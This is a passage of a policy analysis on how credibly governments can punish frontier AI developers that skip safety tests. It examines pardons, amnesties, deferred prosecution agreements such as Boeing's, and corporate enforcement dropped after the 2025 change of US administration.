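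A government cannot make it impossible to break a promise, but it can divide power so that no single person can do so. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how England did this after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers, and Charles II suspended repayments to his bankers in 1672. After the revolution, the Crown depended on Parliament for its taxes and gradually lost the power to dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast argue that these changes let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights. Lenders seem to have trusted this commitment, since the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Historians dispute how much of the later growth in English finance the revolution explains.

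English lenders wanted a promise that the government would not take their money. The credibility of that promise, like the credibility of a threatened fine, depends on whether one officeholder can change the outcome alone. North and Weingast observe that a rule the ruler can easily revise has quite different effects from the same rule when the ruler cannot revise it. California's SB 53 is weak by that standard, because the state's attorney general alone decides whether to sue.

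### Would a later government forgive an AI developer?

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Developers decide how careful to be partly on the basis of the penalty they expect to pay later.
2. A later government may gain by forgiving a developer that is important to the economy, to defence or to competition with China.
3. Developers know this.

If all three are true, developers will discount the threat, even if every official involved is honest.

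Large companies estimate future penalties, as Facebook did before its settlement with the FTC. Individual executives may not look as far ahead, especially if they expect to leave before a fine is imposed. But an executive too short-sighted to consider that a later government might forgive a distant fine will also ignore the fine itself, so short-sightedness does not make the threat stronger.

The best evidence that governments gain from forgiving important companies comes from South Korea, whose presidents have repeatedly pardoned the heads of the conglomerates that dominate its economy. Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung, received a pardon in 1997 for bribery and another in 2009 for financial crimes, the second because the government wanted his help in bidding for the Winter Olympics. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, received one in 2008 after an accounting fraud, and a court jailed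 him in 2013 for embezzling company money in the same year as that pardon. His second pardon, from President Park Geun-hye in 2015, is a clear case of time inconsistency. She had campaigned in 2012 on a promise to restrict pardons for business leaders, but her government said that pardoning Chey would help the economy.

We cannot tell from these cases how many crimes the expectation of a pardon caused. Chey's second offence fits the argument, but he might have committed it anyway, and there is no similar group of tycoons without hope of clemency to compare with. South Korea also differs from the United States. Its presidents serve a single five-year term and cannot seek re-election, so they have less to fear from voters. They were also forgiving individuals' crimes, whereas most of the penalties AI developers face are civil. Still, a US president could easily use the same economic excuse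 for a leading AI developer, and US presidents have already pardoned executives and, in 2025, a company.

A government might enforce a penalty to protect its reputation, since forgiving one developer encourages further violations. How much this matters depends on how far ahead officials look. Suppose enforcing a fine would do $1 billion of economic and political damage now but prevent $400 million of harm in each later year. Officials who care about the next ten years will enforce it because it would prevent $4 billion of harm in that time. But officials who expect to leave in two years, and care only about what happens before then, will not, because it would prevent only $800 million of harm by then.

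Public anger can also push a government to carry out its threats. In 2006 the Italian parliament released more than a third of the country's prisoners at once. *Voters' Response to Public Policies* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2017) compares towns where the released prisoners had stronger and weaker incentives to commit new crimes. Where the incentives were stronger, more of them reoffended, newspapers were more likely to report their crimes, and voters thought worse of the government's ability to control crime. The governing coalition also did worse there at the next national election. The published version, *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (2020), concludes that people vote on a policy's observable effects.

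But voters may also reward leniency. *The Political Cycle of Road Traffic Accidents* (Bertoli and Grembi, 2019) reports that road accidents in Italian towns rise by 1.5% in municipal election years, although the number of deaths does not change. An earlier version of the study attributed the rise mainly to police issuing fewer tickets. *Are sheriffs easing off traffic tickets to sway voters?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that California counties collect about 9% less in traffic fines when their sheriff is up for re-election. Drivers notice getting fewer tickets more than they notice slightly more dangerous roads. Forgiving a developer for a skipped test that hurt nobody looks more like cancelling a speeding ticket than releasing prisoners, especially if many voters use the developer's products. Voters would be much less likely to reward leniency after a catastrophe.

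The next government could also be stricter. If a developer thinks the next government is equally likely to forgive every violation or to collect the fine for every violation it discovers, the two possibilities could cancel out. In the running example, the government has an 80% chance of discovering the skipped test, so the average chance of paying is half of that, or 40%, and the required fine returns to $1.25 billion. Some cases have also continued through changes of government. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly under Donald Trump in 2020, won under Joe Biden in 2024, and kept seeking remedies after Trump returned to office.

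However, strict governments have less power to raise the expected penalty than lenient ones have to lower it. They cannot fine a company more than the statute allowed at the time or revive an offence that a president has pardoned, and they usually cannot bring a federal penalty case more than five years after the violation. The developer can also delay payment by going to court. Google contested its 2017 European fine for seven years, and a case of that length in the United States would overlap at least two presidential terms. If each of two successive governments has a 30% chance of forgiving the developer, the chance that at least one does is 51%. The 50% in the running example therefore does not require an unusually forgiving country, as long as companies can delay payment and later governments cannot reverse the forgiveness.

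Developers surely know all this, since they employ lobbyists and former officials to predict what governments will do. It is less certain that a government would want to help a leading developer.

### When penalties follow political favour

If leniency depends on a company's relations with the government, developers have a reason to spend money on improving those relations. Suppose a developer that skips the test faces a $2.5 billion fine unless the government forgives it, and that $100 million in lobbying and political donations raises the chance of forgiveness from 50% to 90%. The spending cuts the expected penalty from $1.25 billion to $250 million. Including the $100 million, the developer can now expect to profit from skipping the test if doing so saves more than $350 million, whereas without the spending it would have to save more than $1.25 billion.

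A government can also punish a company that has broken no safety rule. Deterrence depends on the difference between what a developer expects to lose by breaking the rule and what it expects to lose by obeying it. Political punishment doesn't change that difference if it falls equally on careful and careless companies, but it makes safety more expensive if it falls more heavily on careful ones. For example, if running the test and acting on the results brought a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in government business, the fine needed to deter the company would rise from $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

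Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in 2026 gave developers some reason to worry about this. The undisputed facts are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not consider Claude safe for either use.

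On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

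Two courts have since disagreed about the government's motives. On August 27 the district court in San Francisco ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It pointed out that the department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place, and had kept negotiating a contract immediately after calling it a risk. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted his argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the retaliation claim. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive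 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court probably would.

The courts disagree, so it is too early to treat the dispute as a proven case of punishment for caring about safety. The district court acknowledged that the government may choose its own suppliers, and a military has legitimate reasons to want software without a vendor's conditions. Still, on either court's account, Anthropic's trouble came from restrictions it regarded as safety measures, not from breaking a safety law. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes other US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

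The dispute also suggests that a government will not always forgive a developer it needs. The administration imposed severe measures on Anthropic even though it behaved as if it needed the company. By August it was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. A developer might reasonably conclude that its importance will protect it only while it is on good terms with the people in power.

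### How people behave when they expect forgiveness

New French presidents used to cancel traffic fines by tradition, so drivers had unusually good reason to expect forgiveness. Before the 1988 election, the campaign group Road Safety counted 652 more road deaths in the first months of the year than in the same period of 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fondest French Election Hope*. Pierre Joxe, a government minister, blamed rising offences and accidents on "irresponsible hopes for an amnesty", according to the same newspaper's *French Urged to Drive Responsibly*. In 1995 Road Safety asked the presidential candidates to rule out another amnesty early in the campaign, without success. Nicolas Sarkozy finally refused to grant one in 2007.

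The French case resembles the AI problem in that people expected an election to cancel their penalties. But the figure comes from a group that was campaigning against the amnesties, and other things, such as the weather, could also have differed between the two years. The French case also concerns individuals facing small fines, while a company has more at stake and more time to think.

Research on tax amnesties comes closer, because many of the taxpayers are companies. An amnesty lets taxpayers settle old tax debts at a discount or without punishment. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, found that an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect another one with lax enforcement, and can increase it if they expect tougher enforcement. In a laboratory experiment, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, found that people complied more after an amnesty combined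 with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone. So forgiveness need not weaken deterrence if people believe that enforcement will be tougher afterwards.

Governments often find that hard to promise. In *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023) count 184 amnesties in 84 countries since 2000. They worked with the tax authority of the Dominican Republic, which offered an amnesty in 2020 after earlier ones in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Taxpayers could clear a known debt by paying 70% of it. The researchers randomly divided about 125,000 debtors into five groups. One group received no message and another received a plain reminder. The other three received the reminder plus either an appeal to help the country through the pandemic, a warning that tax evasion could lead to prison, or a statement that this was the last chance and no such discounts would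 be offered in future.

Without any message, 18.3% of debtors joined the amnesty. The plain reminder raised this by 0.99 percentage points and the "last chance" message raised it by 1.07, so the promise of no more amnesties added almost nothing on average. Perhaps debtors who had seen three amnesties in two decades did not believe it. Only the prison warning clearly increased the amount people paid, by about 25%.

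Larger taxpayers responded more to the "last chance" message. Among those in the top two fifths by number of employees, it raised participation by about five percentage points, from 35% and 45% with no message. Gil and colleagues suggest that large firms may have taken the message as a sign of stricter enforcement, and that they are more likely than small ones to still be in business when the next amnesty comes. Both explanations would apply to a frontier developer. But the experiment measured whether debtors settled old debts, whereas a developer has to decide whether to break a rule. The experiment found no fall in later income tax payments, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude one. Gil and colleagues cite two studies in Argentina with opposite results. In one, messages promoting an amnesty reduced later compliance, and in the other, a property tax amnesty increased it.

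The Italian release of 2006 was a test of conditional clemency. The law took up to three years off the sentences of most prisoners, and almost 22,000 left prison on August 1. But anyone who committed another crime within five years, and was sentenced to more than two years for it, would also have to serve the time taken off their first sentence.

Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used this to measure deterrence. Two people with the same original sentence could leave prison on the same day, one with a year forgiven and the other with two, because the second had entered prison a year later. The second would therefore serve a year more than the first would for any serious new crime. Among 20,950 former prisoners, 11.5% were back in prison within seven months. Each additional month of forgiven time reduced the chance of returning by 0.16 percentage points.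 Among people with the same original sentence, 12.9% of those with less forgiven time than the median returned, compared with 10.2% of those with more.

The researchers could not completely separate the threat of extra time from the effect of having served less, because each additional month forgiven was also one month less spent in prison. The threat also did not clearly deter people whose original sentences were longer than 69 months. The study cannot show whether expecting a pardon encourages crime, because the law covered only offences committed before May 2, 2006, and so gave nobody a reason to commit a new one while parliament debated it. It does show that people who have already benefited from forgiveness can still respond to a threat if the forgiveness is conditional.

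A government could forgive an AI developer on similar terms. Suppose it suspends the hypothetical developer's $1.25 billion fine unless the company skips another test within five years. A second violation would then put $2.5 billion at risk. With a 40% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $1 billion, twice the gain from skipping the test. Suspending the fine does nothing to discourage the first violation, and the threat to collect both fines after a second must also be credible. In Italy, the law automatically restored the forgiven prison time, so no minister had to decide. If a later government could choose to waive both fines, and the developer put the chance of that at 50%, the expected penalty would fall to $500 million, and the developer would lose nothing on average by skipping the test again.

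## Deferred and non-prosecution agreements

A deferred prosecution agreement spares a company on condition that it behaves for a fixed period, much as the Italian release spared prisoners. But breaking the agreement does not automatically bring punishment. US prosecutors, who may by then be working for a different president, decide for themselves whether a company has broken its agreement and what to do about it.

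### How an agreement works

Most agreements begin with an investigation that the company largely carries out itself. Prosecutors hear of possible wrongdoing from a whistleblower, a regulator, the press or the company. The company then hires a law firm to search emails and interview employees, and shares the results with prosecutors because cooperation earns a lower penalty.

The two sides then negotiate. The company admits in a statement of facts what its employees did, and promises not to contradict this in public. It agrees to pay a penalty and sometimes compensation to victims. It promises to improve its compliance programme (the training, checks and reporting lines meant to keep employees within the law) and to report new violations, usually for two or three years. Prosecutors may also require a monitor, an outsider who inspects the company's progress and reports to them.

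Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors have to ask a judge to put the case on hold and, if the company has kept its promises, to dismiss the charge at the end of the term. A non-prosecution agreement is normally a letter between the two sides, with no charge for a judge to consider.

If the company breaks its promises, prosecutors can take it to court for the original offence. They would have a strong case, since the company has signed a confession and agreed that they can use it as evidence. But they can also extend the agreement, negotiate a new one or do nothing.

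### What a judge can review

A US judge has very little say over these agreements. Federal law requires a prompt trial, so prosecutors need a judge's approval to put a case on hold. Some judges took this as permission to ask whether the terms were adequate, but appeals courts disagreed. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a judge could not reject an agreement with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, for being too lenient. The Constitution leaves charging decisions to the executive branch, and the court treated the terms of a deferral as part of those decisions.

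The United Kingdom gives judges a much larger role. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a prosecutor must persuade a judge at two hearings that an agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge's reasons for approving an agreement are normally public. A prosecutor who suspects a breach must prove it to the judge, who can then end the agreement. The judge must also approve any changes to the terms. A British government could still show leniency, because nobody can make a prosecutor allege a breach. The law covers only listed economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, so Parliament would have to extend it before prosecutors could use it for an AI safety offence.

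### Arthur Andersen and the case for agreements

Defenders of these agreements usually begin with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted it in June. The conviction led to a fine of only $500,000, but by the end of August the firm had given up auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

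Prosecutors used agreements much more often after that. A convicted company can lose its licences or government contracts, which harms employees and customers who did nothing wrong. An agreement lets prosecutors collect money and demand reforms without that risk. It also gives companies a reason to report their own violations, some of which prosecutors might never discover otherwise.

Andersen may have been unusual, however. Its business depended on trust in its audits, and clients were already leaving over Enron before the indictment. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. A frontier developer's customers are paying for a useful model, so most would probably stay after a conviction. A developer that relied on defence contracts would have more to lose.

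### Garrett's criticism, and HSBC

The best-known critique is *Too Big to Jail* (2014) by the law professor Brandon Garrett, who collected more than 250 agreements made between 2001 and 2012. Large companies tended to get agreements, while smaller ones were more likely to be convicted. In about two-thirds of the cases, prosecutors charged no individual employees. Only about a quarter of the agreements required a monitor, so prosecutors often relied on companies to report their own progress.

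HSBC, the British bank, is the standard example from finance. In December 2012 it admitted that its controls against money laundering had been so weak that Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers moved at least $881 million through it. It had also handled payments for customers in countries under US sanctions. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion to US authorities, roughly a month of its pre-tax profit, and accepted a monitor for five years. Prosecutors charged none of its executives. Justice Department officials said a conviction could have stripped the bank of its US licence and harmed the wider financial system. Republican staff in the House of Representatives reported in 2016 that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, after British authorities warned of the consequences.

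The monitor complained that HSBC was reforming too slowly, but the public never saw the full reports. A federal judge ordered one released in 2016, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year. It ruled that the judge had no power to supervise the agreement without evidence of misconduct by prosecutors. In December 2017 the Justice Department had the charges dismissed.

About a month later, HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement and paid $101.5 million because its traders had misused clients' confidential information in currency deals. Its Swiss private bank signed one in 2019 for helping Americans evade tax. Both sets of violations took place before the 2012 agreement, so they don't show that it failed to stop HSBC from reoffending.

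### How often companies reoffend

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements were with companies that had settled with it before. JPMorgan, for example, pleaded guilty in 2015 to manipulating currency markets, and in 2020 it paid $920 million and entered into a deferred prosecution agreement.

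Prosecutors have publicly declared a breach in only a handful of the several hundred agreements made since 2000. The Swiss bank UBS pleaded guilty in 2015 after prosecutors found that its currency trading had breached a 2012 non-prosecution agreement over interest-rate manipulation. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid about $207 million for breaching a 2019 agreement over bribery.

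These figures don't measure how well agreements deter misconduct. Monaco's range covers only companies that the government caught twice, and it includes cases like HSBC's in which the later settlement was for older conduct. The small number of declared breaches could mean that companies usually comply or that prosecutors usually overlook violations. Prosecutors don't assign companies to agreements or trials at random, so there is no good comparison group. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements worked.

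### Boeing

Boeing's case is the closest precedent for an AI developer that misleads a safety regulator. Its employees deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, software that could push down the nose of the 737 MAX airliner, and the FAA then set pilot-training requirements without complete information. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

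On January 7, 2021, less than two weeks before the end of Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution for three years. The company agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors estimated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. Under Becker's formula, a penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to pay it. Boeing lost far more from the crashes, over $20 billion in total, but a company whose shortcut never causes an accident faces only the penalty.

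The agreement did not require an independent monitor. *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by a lawyer for the families, notes that a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight on January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement expired. Prosecutors still had six months to look for breaches, and they declared one on May 14.

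They set out their reasons in an attachment to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had strengthened its compliance programme but had not extended it properly to its factories. In assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing had identified a danger in assembling planes out of sequence, but senior executives had put keeping the planes moving ahead of fixing the problem. The compliance department had taken no part in those assessments.

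In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor and probation. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal that December. In his *Order* (2024), he objected to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor and to terms that sidelined the court. The monitor would have reported to prosecutors, Boeing could have rejected one of six candidates, and the judge could not have required Boeing to follow the monitor's advice as a condition of probation.

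Trump returned to office the next month. On May 29, 2025, prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing owed the same further penalty and the same $455 million of spending as under the plea deal, plus $444.5 million for the families. The total was about $1.14 billion, but 40% of it was money Boeing would spend on its own operations, counted from July 2024. The agreement kept all the money in the plea deal but dropped the conviction, the probation and the monitor. Boeing would choose its own "independent compliance consultant" instead. Washington Legal Foundation (2025) observed that for a company already charged, a non-prosecution agreement is about as good an outcome as it can get unless prosecutors drop the case altogether.

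O'Connor thought the agreement inadequate but approved the dismissal on November 6. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also noted that the government had previously insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not reform itself. But a judge must presume that prosecutors act in good faith, so he could have refused only if they had clearly betrayed the public interest, for example by taking a bribe or dropping the case to attend a social event.

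O'Connor was therefore able to block a guilty plea as inadequate but not a more lenient deal. Prosecutors who expect a judge to object to a plea can easily offer such a deal instead.

Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 victims' families supported the agreement and that dozens more did not oppose it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*. The agreement also avoided the delay of a trial and the risk that an acquittal would spare Boeing the additional penalty.

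Other families appealed. They had challenged the 2021 agreement, partly because prosecutors negotiated it without consulting them, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that it was too early to intervene. On March 31, 2026, the court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that this challenge was now moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. It left open whether judges can ever set such agreements aside. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused on May 22 to rehear the case and issued its mandate, which formally ended the appeal, on June 18.

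The private lawsuits continued anyway. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### Justice Department policy since May 2025

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division made leniency more predictable. Previously, companies that reported their own violations could expect a decision not to prosecute, but it wasn't guaranteed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* explains that the new policy guaranteed this outcome to companies that also cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. These companies still have to give up their profits from the violation. The department would offer a non-prosecution agreement to companies that narrowly failed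 to qualify, perhaps because they reported too late.

Even companies that did not report themselves can get an agreement if they cooperate, often with a reduced penalty and no monitor, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

The division also cut back on monitors. The law firm Cadwalader reports that prosecutors may now require a monitor only if the benefits outweigh the cost and burden to the company, and that they must cap the monitor's budget. Shortly before this policy was released, the department ended two monitorships at the commodities company Glencore more than a year early. Both were part of guilty pleas to bribery and market manipulation, so even monitorships that follow a conviction can be ended early. The division also told prosecutors to review existing agreements and consider ending some of them early.

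On March 10, 2026, the department extended a similar policy to all its criminal cases except antitrust. A company that reports itself and fully cooperates will not have to accept a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes that the policy also gives prosecutors more room to consider a company's earlier offences. This could make the department stricter with repeat offenders, depending on how prosecutors use it. In roughly the first half of 2026, at least six companies signed deferred prosecution agreements and another 12 pleaded guilty, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported by Common Dreams. The companies that signed agreements included Stericycle, a medical-waste company that had also signed one over bribery in 2022.

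It is less clear how far overall enforcement has fallen. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 corporate settlements, guilty pleas and formal decisions not to prosecute in 2025, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, found only 34 for 2025. Such counts depend on what a firm includes and what the government publishes. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026) shows that the mix has changed little, with guilty pleas making up about three-quarters of the total every year since 2022. Leniency was also common earlier, with the Justice Department using agreements in about 24% of corporate cases in Trump's first term and 16% under Joe Biden, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025).

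### What an agreement would do to an AI developer

Prosecutors could already offer such an agreement to an AI developer that lied to federal officials about a safety test. The state and European fines are civil, so officials would settle for a smaller fine instead. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier gained $500 million by skipping the test and lying about it. Federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice the gain, or $1 billion. If the developer also had to give up the gain, it would lose $1.5 billion, enough to deter it if it expected a 40% chance of having to pay.

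Now suppose that prosecutors routinely start from a fine of $500 million and halve it for companies that cooperate once caught. If caught, the developer would lose $750 million: the $250 million fine plus its $500 million gain. With a 40% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $300 million, so the developer would be $200 million better off on average if it skipped the test and lied.

The offer to companies that report themselves would not persuade the company to confess. Confessing would spare it prosecution but certainly cost it the $500 million gain, whereas it would expect to lose only $300 million by keeping quiet. A company in its position should confess only if its chance of having to pay is above two-thirds, so the policy will mostly attract companies that already expect prosecutors to catch them.

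An agreement could still make the developer safer. A monitor who understood the technology and had access to the developer's test results and internal messages would make it harder for the developer to hide another violation. However, a developer can release several generations of models during a three-year agreement, so duties written for the model that caused the problem could soon be out of date.

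The developer would also have to believe that a later administration would enforce the agreement. A contract between prosecutors and a company cannot guarantee this, because the two sides can always agree to change it. Boeing and prosecutors can amend their agreement by signing a written change, and prosecutors can end it early at their sole discretion. A clause banning early termination would not help much, since the company would have little reason to object if prosecutors offered to delete it.

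Some terms are harder to undo because they take effect immediately. Boeing had five business days to put its remaining penalty into an escrow account it could not draw on, and the money was due to the Treasury soon after the dismissal. A developer's admissions would also outlast the administration that obtained them. Boeing's agreement binds only two Justice Department offices, and the company may not contradict its admissions in other proceedings, so a state or foreign regulator can rely on those admissions.

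The continuing duties are easier for a later administration to abandon. To protect them, Congress could require a judge to appoint the monitor, receive the reports and approve any early end to the agreement. It could also let the judge rule on breaches and order the company to pay a sum fixed in advance. A judge probably could not force prosecutors to bring a criminal case, but collecting a debt the company had already accepted would raise fewer constitutional problems. Someone outside the Justice Department, such as the monitor, would need the right to report a breach to the judge, because prosecutors could otherwise protect the company by staying silent.

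The agreement would also have to last long enough for a stricter administration to use it. Boeing's agreement runs for two years after it hires its consultant, and prosecutors then have one more year to revive the old charge if they find a breach. If Boeing hired the consultant in 2025 and prosecutors do not extend the term, their power to do so will expire in 2028, before the next president takes office.

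## Cases dropped and orders cancelled after a change of government

To spare Boeing a trial, prosecutors had to sign a public agreement and ask a judge to dismiss the charge. Most enforcement against companies is civil, and officials can usually end a civil case with much less effort. They can close an investigation before suing, dismiss a lawsuit, settle for much less than the government demanded, or reopen a final order and cancel the company's remaining obligations.

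| What officials do | Whose agreement they need | Whether a later government could revive the case |
|---|---|---|
| Close an investigation | Nobody's | Yes, until the time limit for suing runs out, usually five years for a federal penalty |
| Dismiss a civil lawsuit | Usually the company's | Not if they dismiss it "with prejudice", which bars a second suit over the same claims |
| Settle for much less | The company's, and a judge's if the settlement becomes a court order | Generally not, for the violations the settlement covers |
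| Cancel a final order | At most the company's if an agency issued the order, but a judge's if a court did | Probably only by bringing a new case |

Officials can drop cases and cancel orders without a pardon. The public may never hear that a case was dropped, because agencies often investigate companies in secret and close the file without an announcement. After two bribery investigations of the drug company Pfizer disappeared from its quarterly reports to investors, the campaign group Public Citizen listed them as cancelled.

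### Counting the dropped cases

The fullest count is in *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (Claypool, 2026), a study for Public Citizen. Public Citizen used government records, court and securities filings, and news reports to track investigations, lawsuits and other measures against companies that Donald Trump's administration inherited from Joe Biden's in January 2025. Within a year the administration had cancelled 145 of these actions and frozen 14 more. The 159 actions involved 166 companies because some, such as merger challenges, targeted more than one. The Justice Department accounted for 53 of the actions, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for 45, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, for 30.

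Many of the cases were frozen at first. After two months, Public Citizen's *Enforcement Actions Against Over 100 Corporations Stopped by Trump* counted 68 frozen cases and 41 dropped ones. By January 2026 few cases were still frozen and the number dropped had more than tripled, so many of the frozen cases were presumably dropped. The total had grown to 205 companies by October 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*. Jaeger's *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (2026) gives 205 as the number of cases, not companies.

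Public Citizen opposes Trump. Its list is incomplete because agencies do not disclose all their investigations. Claypool acknowledges that an investigation doesn't prove that a company broke the law or that another administration would have taken the case further. Some of the cases were already failing. The FTC had lost an attempt to temporarily block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision before it dropped that case, and the futures markets regulator had lost in court to the betting site Kalshi before it dropped its appeal. Agencies also close some investigations every year under any president, and the study includes no estimate of how many would have ended anyway.

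A third of the companies had ties to the administration, such as a donation to Trump's inauguration. That alone does not show that donations bought leniency, since large companies often donate to inaugurations. Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million and had a case dropped, but both were still fighting federal antitrust lawsuits in the summer of 2025.

Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* found that at least 104 technology companies faced 142 investigations and enforcement actions when Trump returned to office, and that his administration withdrew 38 of these and halted nine in its first six months. Of those 47, 23 concerned cryptocurrency and 11 concerned financial technology. The few that the group classed as AI cases involved the pay and status of workers at Scale AI and two related companies. FTC and SEC investigations of OpenAI, over harm to consumers and statements to investors,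 were still open. These figures show that technology companies can expect leniency in some fields, but none of the cases tested how the administration would treat a frontier developer that broke a safety rule.

### Ripple and the $3.1 billion

Claypool also estimates that at least 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. Ripple, whose business is built around the cryptocurrency XRP, accounts for 58% of that sum. In Claypool's account, Biden's SEC sought $1.95 billion from Ripple and Trump's SEC agreed to settle for $125 million.

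The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, during Trump's first term, alleging that it had sold XRP without registering it as a security. In 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's sales to institutions had broken the law but that its sales to the public through exchanges had not. The SEC then asked for almost $2 billion. In August 2024, five months before Trump returned to office, Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million and issued an injunction against further violations.

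Trump's SEC gave up an appeal against the ruling on exchange sales. If the SEC had won, Torres might have had to reconsider the penalty, but nobody knows how much higher it would have been. Attributing the whole $1.8 billion difference to the new administration's leniency is therefore an overstatement. Another 21% of the $3.1 billion is compensation that prosecutors had sought from the founder of the truck maker Nikola before Trump pardoned him. Without these two cases, about $600 million remains for the other 16 companies.

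The new SEC did try to reduce Ripple's penalty. In May 2025 it agreed with the company to return $75 million of the $125 million and to ask Torres to lift the injunction. She refused in June because the two sides could not escape a court's final judgment by agreement. Both sides dropped their appeals in August, and the full penalty and the injunction stayed in force.

### Toyota's consent order

A company that settles with an agency often accepts a consent order, which lists what it must pay and do. In November 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued one against Toyota's lending arm. The bureau alleged that the company had sent customers who wanted to cancel add-on products to a dead-end hotline, withheld refunds, and knowingly put false information on people's credit reports. The order required the company to return $48 million to customers and pay a $12 million penalty.

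On May 12, 2025, the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, cancelled the bureau's consent order with Toyota. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) is two pages long, gives no reasons, and waives any earlier failure to comply. According to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Lets Toyota Escape Over $40 Million in Customer Refunds* (2025), the termination released Toyota from about $42 million of the refunds it owed customers. Vought did not need a judge's approval because the bureau had issued the order and its terms allowed the bureau to end it.

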